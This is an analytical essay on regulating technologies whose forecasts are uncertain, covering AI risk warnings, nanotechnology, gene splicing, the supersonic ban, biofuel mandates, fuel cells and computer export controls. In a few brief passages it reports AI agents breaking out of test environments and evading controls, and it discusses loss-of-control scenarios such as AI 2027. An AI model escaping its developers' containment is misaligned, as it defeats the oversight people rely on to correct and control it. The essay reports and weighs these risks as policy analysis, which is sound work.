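Nordmann's criticism extended to AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who assumed there would be no human-level AI by 2050 was "making a big assumption", and that it was therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann accused him of treating uncertainty as if it meant equal odds. But Bostrom asked people only to consider the possibility, which is worth doing even at much lower odds. That possibility now looks more plausible than it did then. In 2026 chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and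 OpenAI signed a statement, reprinted by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research".

Nordmann exempted global warming from his critique because, he wrote, people had first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, and the forecast did not depend on a scientific breakthrough. This is a useful test, and an AI warning can fail it at one date and pass it at another. Bareis and colleagues, who apply his critique to AI, found many bold and poorly supported claims in the papers they reviewed. But they searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, and they acknowledge that most writing on the subject appears outside peer-reviewed journals, so their review can't show how strong the best evidence was two years later.

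### Replies to Nordmann

In a 2008 reply to Nordmann, the philosopher Rebecca Roache argued that ethicists should ask which problems matter most, whether present or future, instead of objecting to speculation. In Roache's view, ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies preparing for an unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. Ethicists who considered only likely developments would also have little to tell scientists who are still choosing what to build.

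Appeals to high stakes need a limit, because an advocate can always imagine a larger disaster. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School suggests that the more a writer has to guess about a technology's features, the more the inquiry should stay theoretical and avoid practical recommendations. This rule would stop philosophers from drafting laws for hypothetical machines, but applied strictly, it would lead to the Collingridge dilemma, since by the time nobody has to guess, the technology may be too entrenched to change.

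Attention is also less fixed than Nordmann assumed. A warning can persuade a legislature to pay for new inspectors, so nobody has to stop working on present harms. A legislator who becomes worried about superintelligence may learn enough about AI to take an interest in hiring software. But a committee can't easily add hours to a session. Researchers have begun to use survey experiments to test how much warnings of catastrophe crowd out attention to present harms.

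### What a failed warning proves

Acting on a promise makes it more likely to come true, as happened with Moore's law, whereas acting sensibly on a warning makes it less likely to come true. If engineers warn that a dyke will fail and the government raises it, the fact that the town stays dry does not show that the engineers were wrong.

Some made-up numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that if a warning is sound, the chance of disaster is 50% if everyone ignores it and 5% if the government acts, while if it is a false alarm, the chance is 1% either way. An observer initially thinks the warning is equally likely to be sound or false, and then no disaster follows.

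| What the government did | Chance of no disaster if the warning was sound | Chance of no disaster if it was a false alarm | Observer's new probability that it was sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored the warning | 50% | 99% | 34% |
| Acted on it | 95% | 99% | 49% |

If the government ignored the warning, the quiet outcome is real evidence against it. If the government acted, the observer has learned almost nothing.

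People who raise false alarms can exploit this by claiming that their warning prevented a disaster. To make that claim credible, they have to show that the danger was already developing and that the precaution could have worked. If a dyke was raised after a flood warning, for example, water later rising above a mark at the dyke's old height would be enough evidence.

Warnings can also help bring about what they describe. In 1914, H. G. Wells published a novel about a war fought with atomic bombs. According to Audétat, the physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1933, and it encouraged him to continue his work and to warn that someone had to build such a bomb before the Nazis did. A warning about AI could have a similar effect if it persuades governments to race each other.

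Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, and the chance of that loss is 2%. A regulator who takes 100 such precautions spends $100 million and prevents about $200 million in losses. Yet about 98 of the precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary, so someone who counted only the false alarms would conclude that the regulator had been wrong almost every time.

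This favours precautions that impose little burden and that a legislature can reverse, such as disclosure, but it doesn't favour every precaution. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. In the R Street Institute opinion article *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026), Marc Hyden objects that the ban would hold back medicine, the economy and national defence. If the danger is not real, the harm to patients who would have benefited from the lost medicines is also irreversible.

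### Do AI companies warn out of self-interest?

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) starts with a meeting of cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. Facing evidence that smoking was harmful, they decided to call for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies protect themselves differently, by filling the debate with future risks, which leaves lawmakers less time for the harm that existing products do. Talk of danger also advertises the product, and large companies may be able to afford strict safety rules more easily than small rivals.

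The companies' behaviour gives this some support. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* points out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential" but was lobbying against a minor safety provision within fifteen months. One would expect this from a company that gains from general talk about danger but loses from a specific rule. It would also fit an executive who believed in the danger and disliked that particular rule.

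Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026) answers a related charge, which it attributes to Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, that companies like OpenAI only pretend to be building artificial general intelligence in order to inflate their value. Boine replies that OpenAI's founders set it up to build artificial general intelligence, and that most of the people who first joined did so because they believed in that goal. Their conviction helped them reach results that most people had thought impossible, so the belief was partly self-fulfilling.

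This is a good answer to the claim that the whole project was a pretence. It is weaker evidence that the warnings were sincere, because a person can sincerely want to build such a system and still exaggerate its dangers. Early staff are also a poor guide to a company's later lobbying. People who give something up provide better evidence of sincerity. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in protest, for no obvious commercial gain, warning that AI could be out of control by the end of the next year.

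Motive matters less than either side suggests. A company might have a 90% chance of issuing a warning if its product were dangerous and an 80% chance if it were not. Its warning should then raise the odds of danger by a factor of only about 1.1, because it would probably have issued one anyway, but the warning should not lower them. Cigarette companies had a strong motive to deny that smoking was harmful, and medical research settled the question without anyone needing to know what the executives believed. Reassurances deserve the same suspicion as warnings, since investors like Andreessen could lose money if governments restrict AI.

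The motive behind a warning is more useful for judging the proposed remedy than for judging whether the danger is real. If a company proposes a licence that only it can afford, lawmakers should ask who else supports that design, even if they accept everything the company says about the risk.

### A failed prophecy or an ordinary inference?

Hyden places warnings of AI doom in a long line of failed predictions, including the supposed Mayan prophecy for December 2012. This comparison is a reasonable place to begin, but it is flawed as a statistical argument. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the list contains only failures, whatever the risk was. The Mayan prophecy also offered no mechanism that anyone could test.

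Andreessen's case is more philosophical. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs him as arguing that untestable claims are closer to religion than to science, and that stories of AI doom contradict themselves by imagining a machine clever enough to destroy the world but foolish enough to follow a bad instruction blindly. These stories don't contradict themselves, because a system can be very good at reaching a goal even if its designers failed to give it the right one. His objection about testing is stronger. Nobody can run an experiment on extinction, though people can test for some of the steps that would have to come first, such as AI agents evading their controls.

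People who take the danger seriously say they are doing exactly this when they look at what AI can do, how fast it is improving and how it behaves in tests, and ask where that leads. The best-known example is AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says they started with that year's AI capabilities and repeatedly asked "what happens next?" until they reached a point where a company had to choose between shutting down its AI and risking the loss of control.

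A chain of plausible steps is less likely than it feels. If a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has only a 26% chance of happening. That would still be an enormous probability for a catastrophe, and there may be other routes to the same outcome. If a scenario includes dates, readers can also check it against events as time passes. AI 2027 described AI systems beginning to do real research in 2026, and they did.

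By Nordmann's own test, part of the warning now looks like an ordinary inference, because the growth in capability is measurable and AI agents have already broken out of a test environment. The claim that more capable systems would overpower humanity needs further premises about what they would aim for and whether people could stop them. Sceptics have good questions about these premises, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found that they had made their case mostly in the media, with hardly any rigorous scholarly versions. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, take long-term risks seriously but reject talk of AI as either saviour or destroyer.

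Numerical estimates of the danger come mostly from judgment. One of Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. No test result yields that figure or one close to zero.

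## Nanotechnology and the risks regulators were told to expect

In 2003 the US Congress also faced a danger from nanotechnology that nobody could reliably quantify. Nanotechnology is the manipulation of matter on the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. A human hair is about 100,000 nanometres wide. Some promoters expected nanotechnology to end poverty and disease, while some critics feared it would end humanity. Regulators ended up with the more ordinary problem of finding out whether very small particles in paints, plastics and cosmetics were toxic.

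### How the fear reached Congress

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described machines the size of molecules that would build products by guiding chemical reactions. If such machines could copy themselves, an accident might be hard to stop. If one machine and all its copies each made a new copy every hour, there would be almost 17 million of them within a day. "Grey goo" is the popular name for what would be left if they used up everything around them.

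Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the fear to a wide audience in April 2000, when he wrote in Wired magazine that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were "threatening to make humans an endangered species". Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about a swarm of intelligent nanoscale robots, followed in November 2002.

Five months later, both works appeared in the briefing paper for a congressional hearing, printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003). The committee's staff wrote that many experts considered Joy's forecasts closer to science fiction, but that his article had started a debate. They also called the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment one of the "more salient concerns". The particles were small enough to enter living things easily, and scientists had completed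 few thorough studies of them.

Legislators heard about the ordinary risks of nanosized particles and the extraordinary risk of grey goo on the same morning, and several of them distinguished between the two. The chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, said that grey goo was "not a fear I share". Ralph Hall, the senior Democrat, set aside the concerns that sounded like science fiction but said there were "very real issues" with nanosized particles.

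Two other contributions show how a remote danger can affect the treatment of a near one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil took self-replicating machines seriously and proposed defences against them. But he called near-term uses, such as nanoparticles, "more benign in their potential dangers" and thought existing safety rules were sufficient for them. Representative Nick Smith accused campaigners of blurring real risks with imaginary ones, and said it was unfair that some called nanotechnology "the next asbestos". That comparison was about inhaled fibres, not self-replicating machines. Legislators may find it easier to dismiss a sober warning about a technology that is known for attracting wild ones.

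### What Congress ordered

The U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) became law that December. It told the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether the "responsible development" of nanotechnology required standards, guidelines or strategies. Congress listed six subjects:

- self-replicating nanoscale machines or devices
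- the release of such machines into natural environments
- encryption
- defensive technologies
- the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence
- its use in developing artificial intelligence

The list did not mention toxic particles, though the Council could add to it. Congress covered them only in general terms, in a separate clause requiring the federal programme to consider ethical, legal and environmental concerns. Even that clause singled out enhanced human intelligence and AI "which exceeds human capacity" as examples.

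The Act's budget shows Congress's priorities more clearly. For the 2005 fiscal year it authorised about $810 million across five agencies. The National Science Foundation could receive $385 million and the Department of Energy $317 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which would have to judge whether new nanomaterials were safe, could receive $5.5 million, or about 0.7% of the total. Other agencies could also pay for safety research, but most of the money was for developing the technology.

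The study list is still in the U.S. Code. When Congress amended that section in 2017, it changed how often the programme had to be reviewed but kept all six subjects. Nobody has to act on the list any more, because the law required the study only once.

### What the study found

The National Research Council published the results in *A Matter of Size* (2006). Congress had also asked whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible manufacturing method. In self-assembly, random motion brings molecules together, and the arrangements that bind most firmly tend to last. The committee found that manufacturers already made membranes and simple medical sensors this way.

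Complex machines are much harder, because simple self-assembly can't correct errors. Suppose each part has a 99.9% chance of joining correctly. A device with 100 parts would come out right about 90% of the time, one with 1,000 parts about 37% of the time, and one with 10,000 parts less than once in 20,000 attempts. Living cells overcome this problem by sorting and correcting as they build.

The committee then considered Drexler's more ambitious proposal, in which machines would place molecules exactly where a designer wanted them. The supporting calculations used accepted science, but the machines could be built only with tools that did not yet exist. The committee concluded that the speed, error rate and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", though it did not call them impossible, and it recommended funding experiments that could test the theory.

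Congress's request to the National Research Council on the responsible development of nanotechnology named replicating machines, but the council's committee concentrated on research into health, safety and the environment. Some evidence suggested that engineered nanomaterials could harm laboratory animals, but the results were inconclusive because many experiments lacked well-defined controls. The committee's main recommendation on responsible development was to fund better toxicology research, and it thought some precautions were sensible in the meantime.

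### How a funding claim became a regulatory problem

Klaessig (2021) argues in *Traversing Technology Trajectories* that the promises about nanotechnology caused regulators more trouble than the fear did. He had represented a chemical company in the industry's discussions with the EPA, so he had first-hand knowledge of the subject but also ties to the industry.

The US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which coordinates research across federal agencies, around 2000. Its founders defined nanotechnology as work with matter roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in size, where "unique" phenomena made new applications possible. Mihail Roco, one of the founders, later recalled that in 1999 he had five months to persuade five or six agencies to make nanotechnology a top priority. He looked for something that would surprise each agency, such as 30% lighter rockets for NASA, because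 "people are not interested" in just an improvement.

Klaessig regards this as acceptable exaggeration between officials who knew how budgets worked. But after the budget negotiations, the claim of uniqueness entered the 2003 Act, which referred to "fundamentally new" properties, and from there it reached the EPA.

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA has 90 days to respond when a company wants to sell a new chemical. The agency combines any test results the company provides with results from similar chemicals already in use. If 2 of 100 closely related chemicals had turned out to be dangerous, for example, the agency would have a rough idea of the risk before seeing any new tests.

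If a nanomaterial had unique properties, the EPA could not know whether any existing chemical was similar enough to be a guide, or whether standard tests would detect everything that mattered. The unique property might even be toxicity. The claim that nanomaterials were unique had helped to win research money, but it also gave the EPA a reason to doubt its methods.

The EPA decided that carbon nanotubes, which are tiny hollow cylinders of carbon, were a new form of carbon. It treated each company's nanotubes as a separate substance until it had enough data to recognise a class, so each company had to supply its own safety data. The EPA let some companies sell nanotubes under orders that limited production and required protective equipment for workers. Others could get an exemption by showing that their process exposed almost nobody to the nanotubes. As Klaessig puts it, the agency used exposure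 to make up for an incomplete definition.

Carbon black, a powder used mainly in tyres, is also a nanomaterial, but regulators treated it differently. Companies had made it since the 1930s and produced about 10 million tonnes a year, compared with a few hundred tonnes of nanotubes. The EPA concluded that the law did not let it treat a chemical as new based on particle size alone, so it had no basis for reopening its listing of carbon black, silver or other familiar materials.

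Klaessig's account probably puts too much weight on the promoters' promises. If nanotubes behave differently from graphite or soot, those materials would have been poor guides to nanotube toxicity even if the promoters had described nanotubes modestly. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified one type of carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic, so the EPA had good reason for caution. The promoters exaggerated by calling all materials in a size range "unique" when only some were, which left the regulator to find out which ones.

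### Biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handled the same promises better. Between 1970 and 2015 it received 359 applications for drug products containing nanomaterials and approved them at a slightly higher rate than other drugs. Klaessig attributes this to the FDA's long experience with big claims, which accompany almost every new drug. A company has to prove its claim in stages, and the agency can stop the process at any stage. The FDA also used its own size limit of up to 1,000 nanometres instead of the initiative's limit of 100 nanometres.

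He thinks biotechnology had a similar advantage. Its promoters proposed using biological means, such as altered genes, for biological ends, such as treating disease. Regulators had usually studied the same subject at university as the researchers, so they could judge the claims. This familiarity may also have made regulators too receptive. French regulators accepted a genetically modified maize, but the prime minister overturned the decision after farmers and consumers objected.

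Klaessig then asked which of the two histories AI would resemble:

| Feature | AI compared with biotechnology | AI compared with nanotechnology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | Like | Like |
| Promises | Unlike | Like |
| Sources of invention | Like | Unlike |
| Judged as a process or technique | Like | Unlike |
| Judged as products | Like | Like |
| Receptiveness of regulators | Unlike | Unlike |
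| Creation of new markets | Unlike | Like |

AI's promises resemble those of nanotechnology because both technologies come from one field and produce results in another. A regulator assessing a driverless car has to understand both driving and the software that replaces the driver. Assessing a program that predicts whether a chemical is poisonous is harder, because scientists may not fully understand the process the software is supposed to model.

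Regulators' receptiveness is unlike either precedent because, when Klaessig was writing, it was unclear who would regulate most uses of AI. His ratings are one person's qualitative judgment, and they do not entirely agree with his text. The table likens AI to biotechnology in that regulators judge it as a process, but his conclusion lists this as one of two points on which neither history offers guidance.

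### Old laws and new particles

The political scientist Christopher Bosso gives less weight to visions of the future. His *Settling into the midstream?* (2016) reviews nearly 90 scholarly papers on nanotechnology governance from 2003 to 2013. He agrees that describing the technology as unique was essential to winning government support. But he calls the idea an "analytical and practical dead end" for people trying to regulate it, because it left them either waiting for the unknown to become known or banning everything until it did. Most scholars soon began comparing nanotechnology with earlier technologies.

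By then the EPA's options depended mainly on decisions made long before, which had nothing to do with grey goo or promises of lighter rockets. When Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in 1976, it exempted about 62,000 existing chemicals, including many solids such as silica, from systematic testing. Companies could keep safety data from the public by claiming commercial secrecy. In 1991 a federal court rejected most of the EPA's ban on asbestos, and by the time of Bosso's review the agency had not tried again to use the law to take a substance off the market.

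In 2008 and 2009 the EPA ran a voluntary programme asking companies for information to fill gaps in its knowledge, but it received little. In December 2011 the agency's inspector general found that the EPA had enough legal authority over nanomaterials but "does not currently have sufficient information or processes" to manage their risks. Congress revised the chemicals law in 2016, and Bosso thinks the spread of new nanomaterials was part of the reason.

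The European Union heard similar promises about nanotechnology, but in 2006 it adopted REACH, a general chemicals law that made companies responsible for supplying more safety data. European regulators also argued over how to define a nanomaterial, but they started with stronger powers to demand information than US regulators had. This supports Bosso's view that the existing law mattered more than the vision for nanotechnology, although Europe and the United States differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove it.

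### Did either expectation distort priorities?

The fear of grey goo clearly influenced what Congress asked for, since self-replicating machines would hardly have headed the list without it. It is less clear that the request went beyond the evidence, because experts disagreed about whether the machines were possible, and a study is a reasonable response to such a disagreement. A ban on nanotechnology research, which some groups wanted, would have been much harder to justify.

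Congress's interest in replicating machines also appears to have diverted few resources. Congress asked for only one study, attached to a review that was going to happen anyway. Nothing in the hearing or the Act suggests that anyone moved money from toxicology to research on replicating machines. The list could still have done harm if the Council had followed it literally and neglected particles, but the committee used its freedom to consider the evidence available at the time.

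The promises deserve more criticism. They helped bring hundreds of millions of dollars a year into nanotechnology, and some went well beyond what anyone knew. In 2003 Roco projected a market of $1 trillion by 2015, yet in 2006 the National Research Council still thought it was too early to quantify the economic impact. But public investment in research can be worthwhile without an accurate forecast, and the council's committee thought the programme was going well. The stronger criticism is that work on safety started late and stayed small.

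In 2001 the National Science Foundation invited proposals for research on nanotechnology's effects on society, but it received few and funded none. By the 2005 fiscal year, federal agencies were spending $34.8 million on health, safety and environmental research, about 3% of their $1.1 billion in nanotechnology spending. By 2010 they were spending $91.6 million, about 5% of $1.7 billion. Officials said the amount had tripled, but it had grown by a factor of about 2.6. Nobody has established what the right share would have been, and toxicologists could have used only a limited amount of money well while they lacked reliable methods.

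Regulators waited longest for information. The EPA did not issue a rule requiring companies to report what they knew about their nanomaterials until January 2017, more than 13 years after the Act. The promises can explain only part of that delay, because the weaknesses of the 1976 law affected ordinary chemicals too. The extent of any harm to health is unknown. Neither Klaessig nor Bosso describes widespread illness caused by nanomaterials, but this is weak reassurance because few people were collecting data and diseases like those caused by asbestos take decades to appear.

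The early fear may even have increased attention to nanotechnology's environmental risks rather than crowding it out. Joy and Crichton drew attention to the technology's dangers, and the resulting hearing included Vicki Colvin, a chemist whose centre at Rice University studied how nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment. Eight months later the Act required research on environmental concerns.

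But other worries also drew attention to safety. Klaessig dates the concern about safety to 2002 and 2003, when more companies became involved, and says that industry raised the issue with the EPA. Bosso found that many early papers warned of a public backlash like the one against genetically modified food, and Hall gave the same warning at the hearing. By then, the National Science Foundation was already supporting Colvin's centre. Grey goo probably made safety harder to ignore, but no one can say how much of the safety budget it accounts for.

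### How far the precedent applies to AI

Nanotechnology is only one case, and people remember it partly because killer robots and sunscreen contrast so sharply. The lesson would be different for a technology whose early alarming forecast came true. Most of the evidence also comes from the United States and from people who were involved. Klaessig worked for the industry, and the National Science Foundation funded Bosso's research.

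Even the study list looks less foolish now, because its last subject, the use of nanotechnology to develop AI, has turned out to matter a great deal. The National Research Council noted in 2006 that chip factories were already producing circuits with wires 90 nanometres wide. Today's AI runs on descendants of those chips and outperforms people at many tasks, although Congress was probably thinking of more exotic hardware.

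The biggest difference between AI and nanotechnology is the evidence for the feared capability. In 2006 nobody could build even a simple version of Drexler's machines, so there were no failures to observe. By 2026 regulators could examine real AI agents, including some that had broken out of their test environment.

The near and remote dangers of nanotechnology also came from different technologies. Research on whether nanotubes scar the lungs would have revealed nothing about replicating machines, so money spent on one danger did nothing to address the other. With AI, the same general-purpose model may give biased advice today and be the basis of a more dangerous system later. Some of the work, such as giving outside researchers access to models or requiring companies to report incidents, could help with both present and future dangers. Other work, such as checking hiring software for discrimination,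 reveals little about whether a model could escape its developer's control.

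## Earlier rules whose forecasts proved wrong

Congress's worry about self-replicating machines led only to a study, so little depended on whether such machines were possible. US rules on gene splicing, supersonic flight, computer exports and biofuel, and German support for fuel cells, relied much more heavily on forecasts of how a technology would develop, and each forecast proved wrong. Officials loosened the gene-splicing rules within three years, but the ban on supersonic flight over land has lasted more than fifty years.

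### Gene splicing under the 1976 guidelines

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another, usually a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The result is called recombinant DNA. Some biologists feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread disease. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues to suspend the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on terms for resuming them.

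The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that prohibited a few kinds of experiment and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, a sealed one built for the most dangerous germs. The guidelines also required weakened bacteria for many experiments. In the middle grade of weakened strain, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. The guidelines treated DNA from primates as more dangerous than DNA from frogs or insects, on the untested theory that viruses hidden in primate DNA were more likely to infect people.

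Later evidence was mostly reassuring. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria, which survives poorly in the human gut, could not easily become a cause of epidemics. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tested the danger directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into laboratory bacteria and exposing mice to them. The DNA was far less infectious in this form than as the ordinary virus. This was better evidence than the absence of accidents, which containment might have explained.

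The NIH relaxed its guidelines on recombinant DNA research in December 1978 and several more times over the next few years. By the early 1980s, most experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest level of containment. Starting in 1982, diabetics could buy human insulin made by altered bacteria.

The NIH could relax its guidelines without asking Congress. Legislators had introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA by the end of 1977, but none passed. If one had put the 1976 containment levels into law, each relaxation might have required another law. The people the guidelines restricted also had the skill to test the assumptions behind them, and could continue most of their work under them.

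Those people had an interest in the result. The NIH was regulating research it paid for, and many members of its advisory committee were biologists. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, added more outsiders to the committee. The mouse experiments are a reason to think the relaxation was based on evidence, but a committee of researchers might have relaxed the rules on weaker evidence.

### The ban on supersonic flight over land

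An aircraft that flies faster than sound creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In the 1960s the US government was paying for the design of a supersonic airliner and expected airlines to buy large numbers of them. Its planners knew that noise would be a problem. According to Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's *Advice and Dissent* (1974), President Kennedy's proposal for the airliner predicted "some scattered public reaction" to booms that suddenly raised air pressure by 1.5 pounds per square foot, and compared booms of 2.5 pounds to nearby thunder. The noise would reach everyone in a strip tens of miles wide along the whole supersonic part of the route.

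According to NASA, a sonic boom in Colorado in 1968 blew out 200 windows in the Air Force chapel and injured a dozen people. Less than two months later, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set standards for sonic booms. The FAA proposed a ban on civil supersonic flight over land. Congress cancelled the American supersonic airliner in May 1971, but the FAA still adopted the ban in 1973.

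The British and French Concorde was the only airliner left that the ban could affect much. Airlines flew 14 of them, and the last retired in 2003. The ban probably helped to keep the predicted fleets from appearing, so their absence isn't simply a failed forecast. An airline that can't fly at full speed from New York to Los Angeles has less reason to buy a supersonic aircraft. High fuel costs also put buyers off, and it is hard to say how much the ban contributed.

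The FAA chose to limit speed instead of noise. Its *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that in 1973 researchers couldn't identify an acceptable level of boom, and that booms couldn't be monitored or controlled well enough for a noise rule. The agency foresaw that aircraft might fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it created special authorisations partly so that future aircraft could demonstrate this.

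The FAA therefore knew in 1973 that its assumption might fail, and it had the power to change the rule once the assumption failed, but nothing required it to check. Its later attempts at rulemaking mostly concerned noise at take-off and landing. It asked for information in 1986, proposed a standard in 1990 and withdrew the proposal in 1994. In 2018 Congress told it to take the lead on supersonic policy. It made another proposal in 2020, but then began negotiating an international standard instead.

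On 10 February 2025 the company Boom Supersonic flew an aircraft faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground, using a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels faster in warm air, and air is usually warmer near the ground, so a shock wave bends upwards as it descends. If the aircraft flies high enough and only a little faster than sound, the shock wave turns back before it reaches the ground.

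An executive order of 6 June 2025 directed the FAA to repeal the ban. A year later, the agency proposed to allow supersonic flight if the boom's pressure at the surface is no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, less than a tenth of the level at which Kennedy's planners expected scattered complaints. Public comments closed on 17 August 2026, and DLA Piper (2026) described the rule as still pending on 25 August. The 1973 ban applies until the FAA finishes the rule, which it aims to do by mid-2027, along with a broader set of noise standards. Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) notes that Congress is considering a bill of its own.

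The proposed limit also depends on what engineers can do now. NASA is testing the X-59, an aircraft whose shape is meant to soften the boom instead of bending it away. Any boom above 0.11 pounds would still break the rule, even if people on the ground hardly minded it. But the FAA says its later rule will set out a process for periodic review, which the 1973 ban lacked.

The public's dislike of sonic booms was well documented, so the original ban was not an obvious distortion. A stronger criticism is that the FAA kept limiting speed after it became possible to limit noise instead, though nobody knows exactly when that was. The ban's cost is also hard to estimate. The FAA expects its proposal to save about $2.4 million in processing special authorisations, but that figure excludes the value of any aircraft that companies never designed because of the ban.

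### A mandate for a fuel that hardly existed

Cellulosic biofuel comes from stalks, grass, wood and other tough plant matter rather than grain. This material is plentiful, but its sugars are much harder to extract than those in a corn kernel. In 2006 President George W. Bush set a goal of making cellulosic ethanol competitive within six years. The Energy Independence and Security Act of December 2007 required fuel suppliers to use 16 billion gallons of cellulosic biofuel a year by 2022.

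Companies struggled to build plants that worked at full scale, and several of the best known went bankrupt. Congress had allowed for some delay by requiring the EPA to estimate each year how much cellulosic fuel companies would produce and, if the estimate was below the Act's target, to lower the requirement to match.

| Year | Target in the 2007 Act (million gallons) | Requirement after the EPA's waiver (million gallons) | Share of the target |
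| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 100 | 6.5 | 6.5% |
| 2013 | 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.08% |
| 2016 | 4,250 | 230 | 5.4% |
| 2019 | 8,500 | 418 | 4.9% |
| 2022 | 16,000 | 630 | 3.9% |

Even the reduced figures were too high at first. For 2012 the EPA expected nearly 9 million gallons, but companies registered only about 20,000. Refiners that couldn't find the fuel had to buy credits from the government. They sued, and in January 2013 a federal appeals court threw out the 2012 requirement. The EPA had deliberately leaned towards optimism to encourage investment, but the court ruled that the Act required a neutral prediction, unaffected by hopes of a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

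The rise after 2013 came mostly from landfill gas, a fuel that few people had in mind in 2007. In 2014 the EPA decided that this gas could count as cellulosic when vehicles ran on it, and within a few years it supplied nearly all of the total.

Congress never repealed the targets, probably in part because of the waivers. Without waivers, refiners would have faced an impossible requirement and demanded a new law. Ethanol producers and farm states also had good reason to leave the Act alone, because the same programme created a market for up to 15 billion gallons a year of conventional biofuel, mostly corn ethanol. Reopening the cellulosic target would have exposed the corn target to attack as well.

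Much of the environmental benefit that supporters had promised depended on cellulosic fuel, which wasn't produced in the required amounts. The Act required 36 billion gallons of biofuel for 2022, including 16 billion gallons of cellulosic fuel. Cellulosic fuel had to produce at least 60% less greenhouse gas than petrol over its whole life cycle, compared with 20% less for corn ethanol from new factories.

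### German support for fuel cells

A fuel cell makes electricity from hydrogen, and a car that runs on one emits only water. Daimler showed its first fuel-cell vehicle in 1994. A few years later it expected to be selling such cars by 2004, but that year it had only a small test fleet.

Budde and Konrad (2019), in *Tentative governing of fuel cell innovation in a dynamic network of expectations*, followed the German policy debate from 1994 to 2011. They found that the government gave substantial support only after people had connected hopes for fuel cells to expectations about the whole future energy system. This adds to van Lente's account of how a promise becomes a requirement by suggesting that a promise may depend on other promises. For instance, a ministry that already expects the country to produce a lot of hydrogen has more reason to fund cars that use it.

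Officials also prepared in case enthusiasm faded. A national programme begun in 2006 committed about €1.4 billion over ten years, half from the government and half from industry. Such a long commitment is harder to abandon after one bad year, and companies that have invested their own money have a reason to stay. Budde and Konrad judge that the efforts to stabilise support succeeded.

The programme still had to adapt to a change from outside the field. Interest in battery cars grew quickly in the late 2000s, and in 2009 the government set a target of one million electric vehicles by 2020. The organisation that managed the fuel-cell programme began to manage battery projects too. Officials had guarded against disappointment with fuel cells themselves, but a rival technology could weaken the case for them even if every fuel-cell project went to plan.

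Stable support is useful if a technology is only delayed, but wasteful if a competing technology has already won the market. In 2011 it was not yet clear which was true of hydrogen cars. By 2025 Germany had more than 1.5 million battery cars and only a couple of thousand hydrogen cars, so the original forecast had failed, at least for cars. Some of the research may still be useful for lorries or industry.

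### Export controls on powerful computers

In the early 1990s the United States required companies to get a licence before exporting powerful computers to many countries, because the machines could help a government design nuclear weapons, break codes or plan a battle. Officials measured a computer's power in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like the compute thresholds in recent AI laws, the rule used computing power as a stand-in for danger, although MTOPS measured a machine's speed, not the total computation spent on a task.

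The controls rested on the assumption that powerful computers would remain few enough to track. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) recall in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* that only a few supercomputers once existed, nearly all from US companies. In February 1994 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (1994) raised the threshold in the legal definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS.

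In January 1996 the United States sorted every country into four tiers for exports of high-performance computers. Exports to tier 1, which included Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences. Tier 2 covered much of Latin America and South-East Asia, and countries such as Poland and South Korea. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan, and had separate thresholds for civilian and military users. Exports to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea, were practically impossible.

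| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | Where it applied |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | General definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 2,000 | Tier 3, military and weapons-related users |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Tier 3, civilian users |
| January 1996 | 10,000 | Tier 2 |
| August 1999 | 6,500 | Tier 3, military users |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | Tier 3, civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Tier 3, all users |
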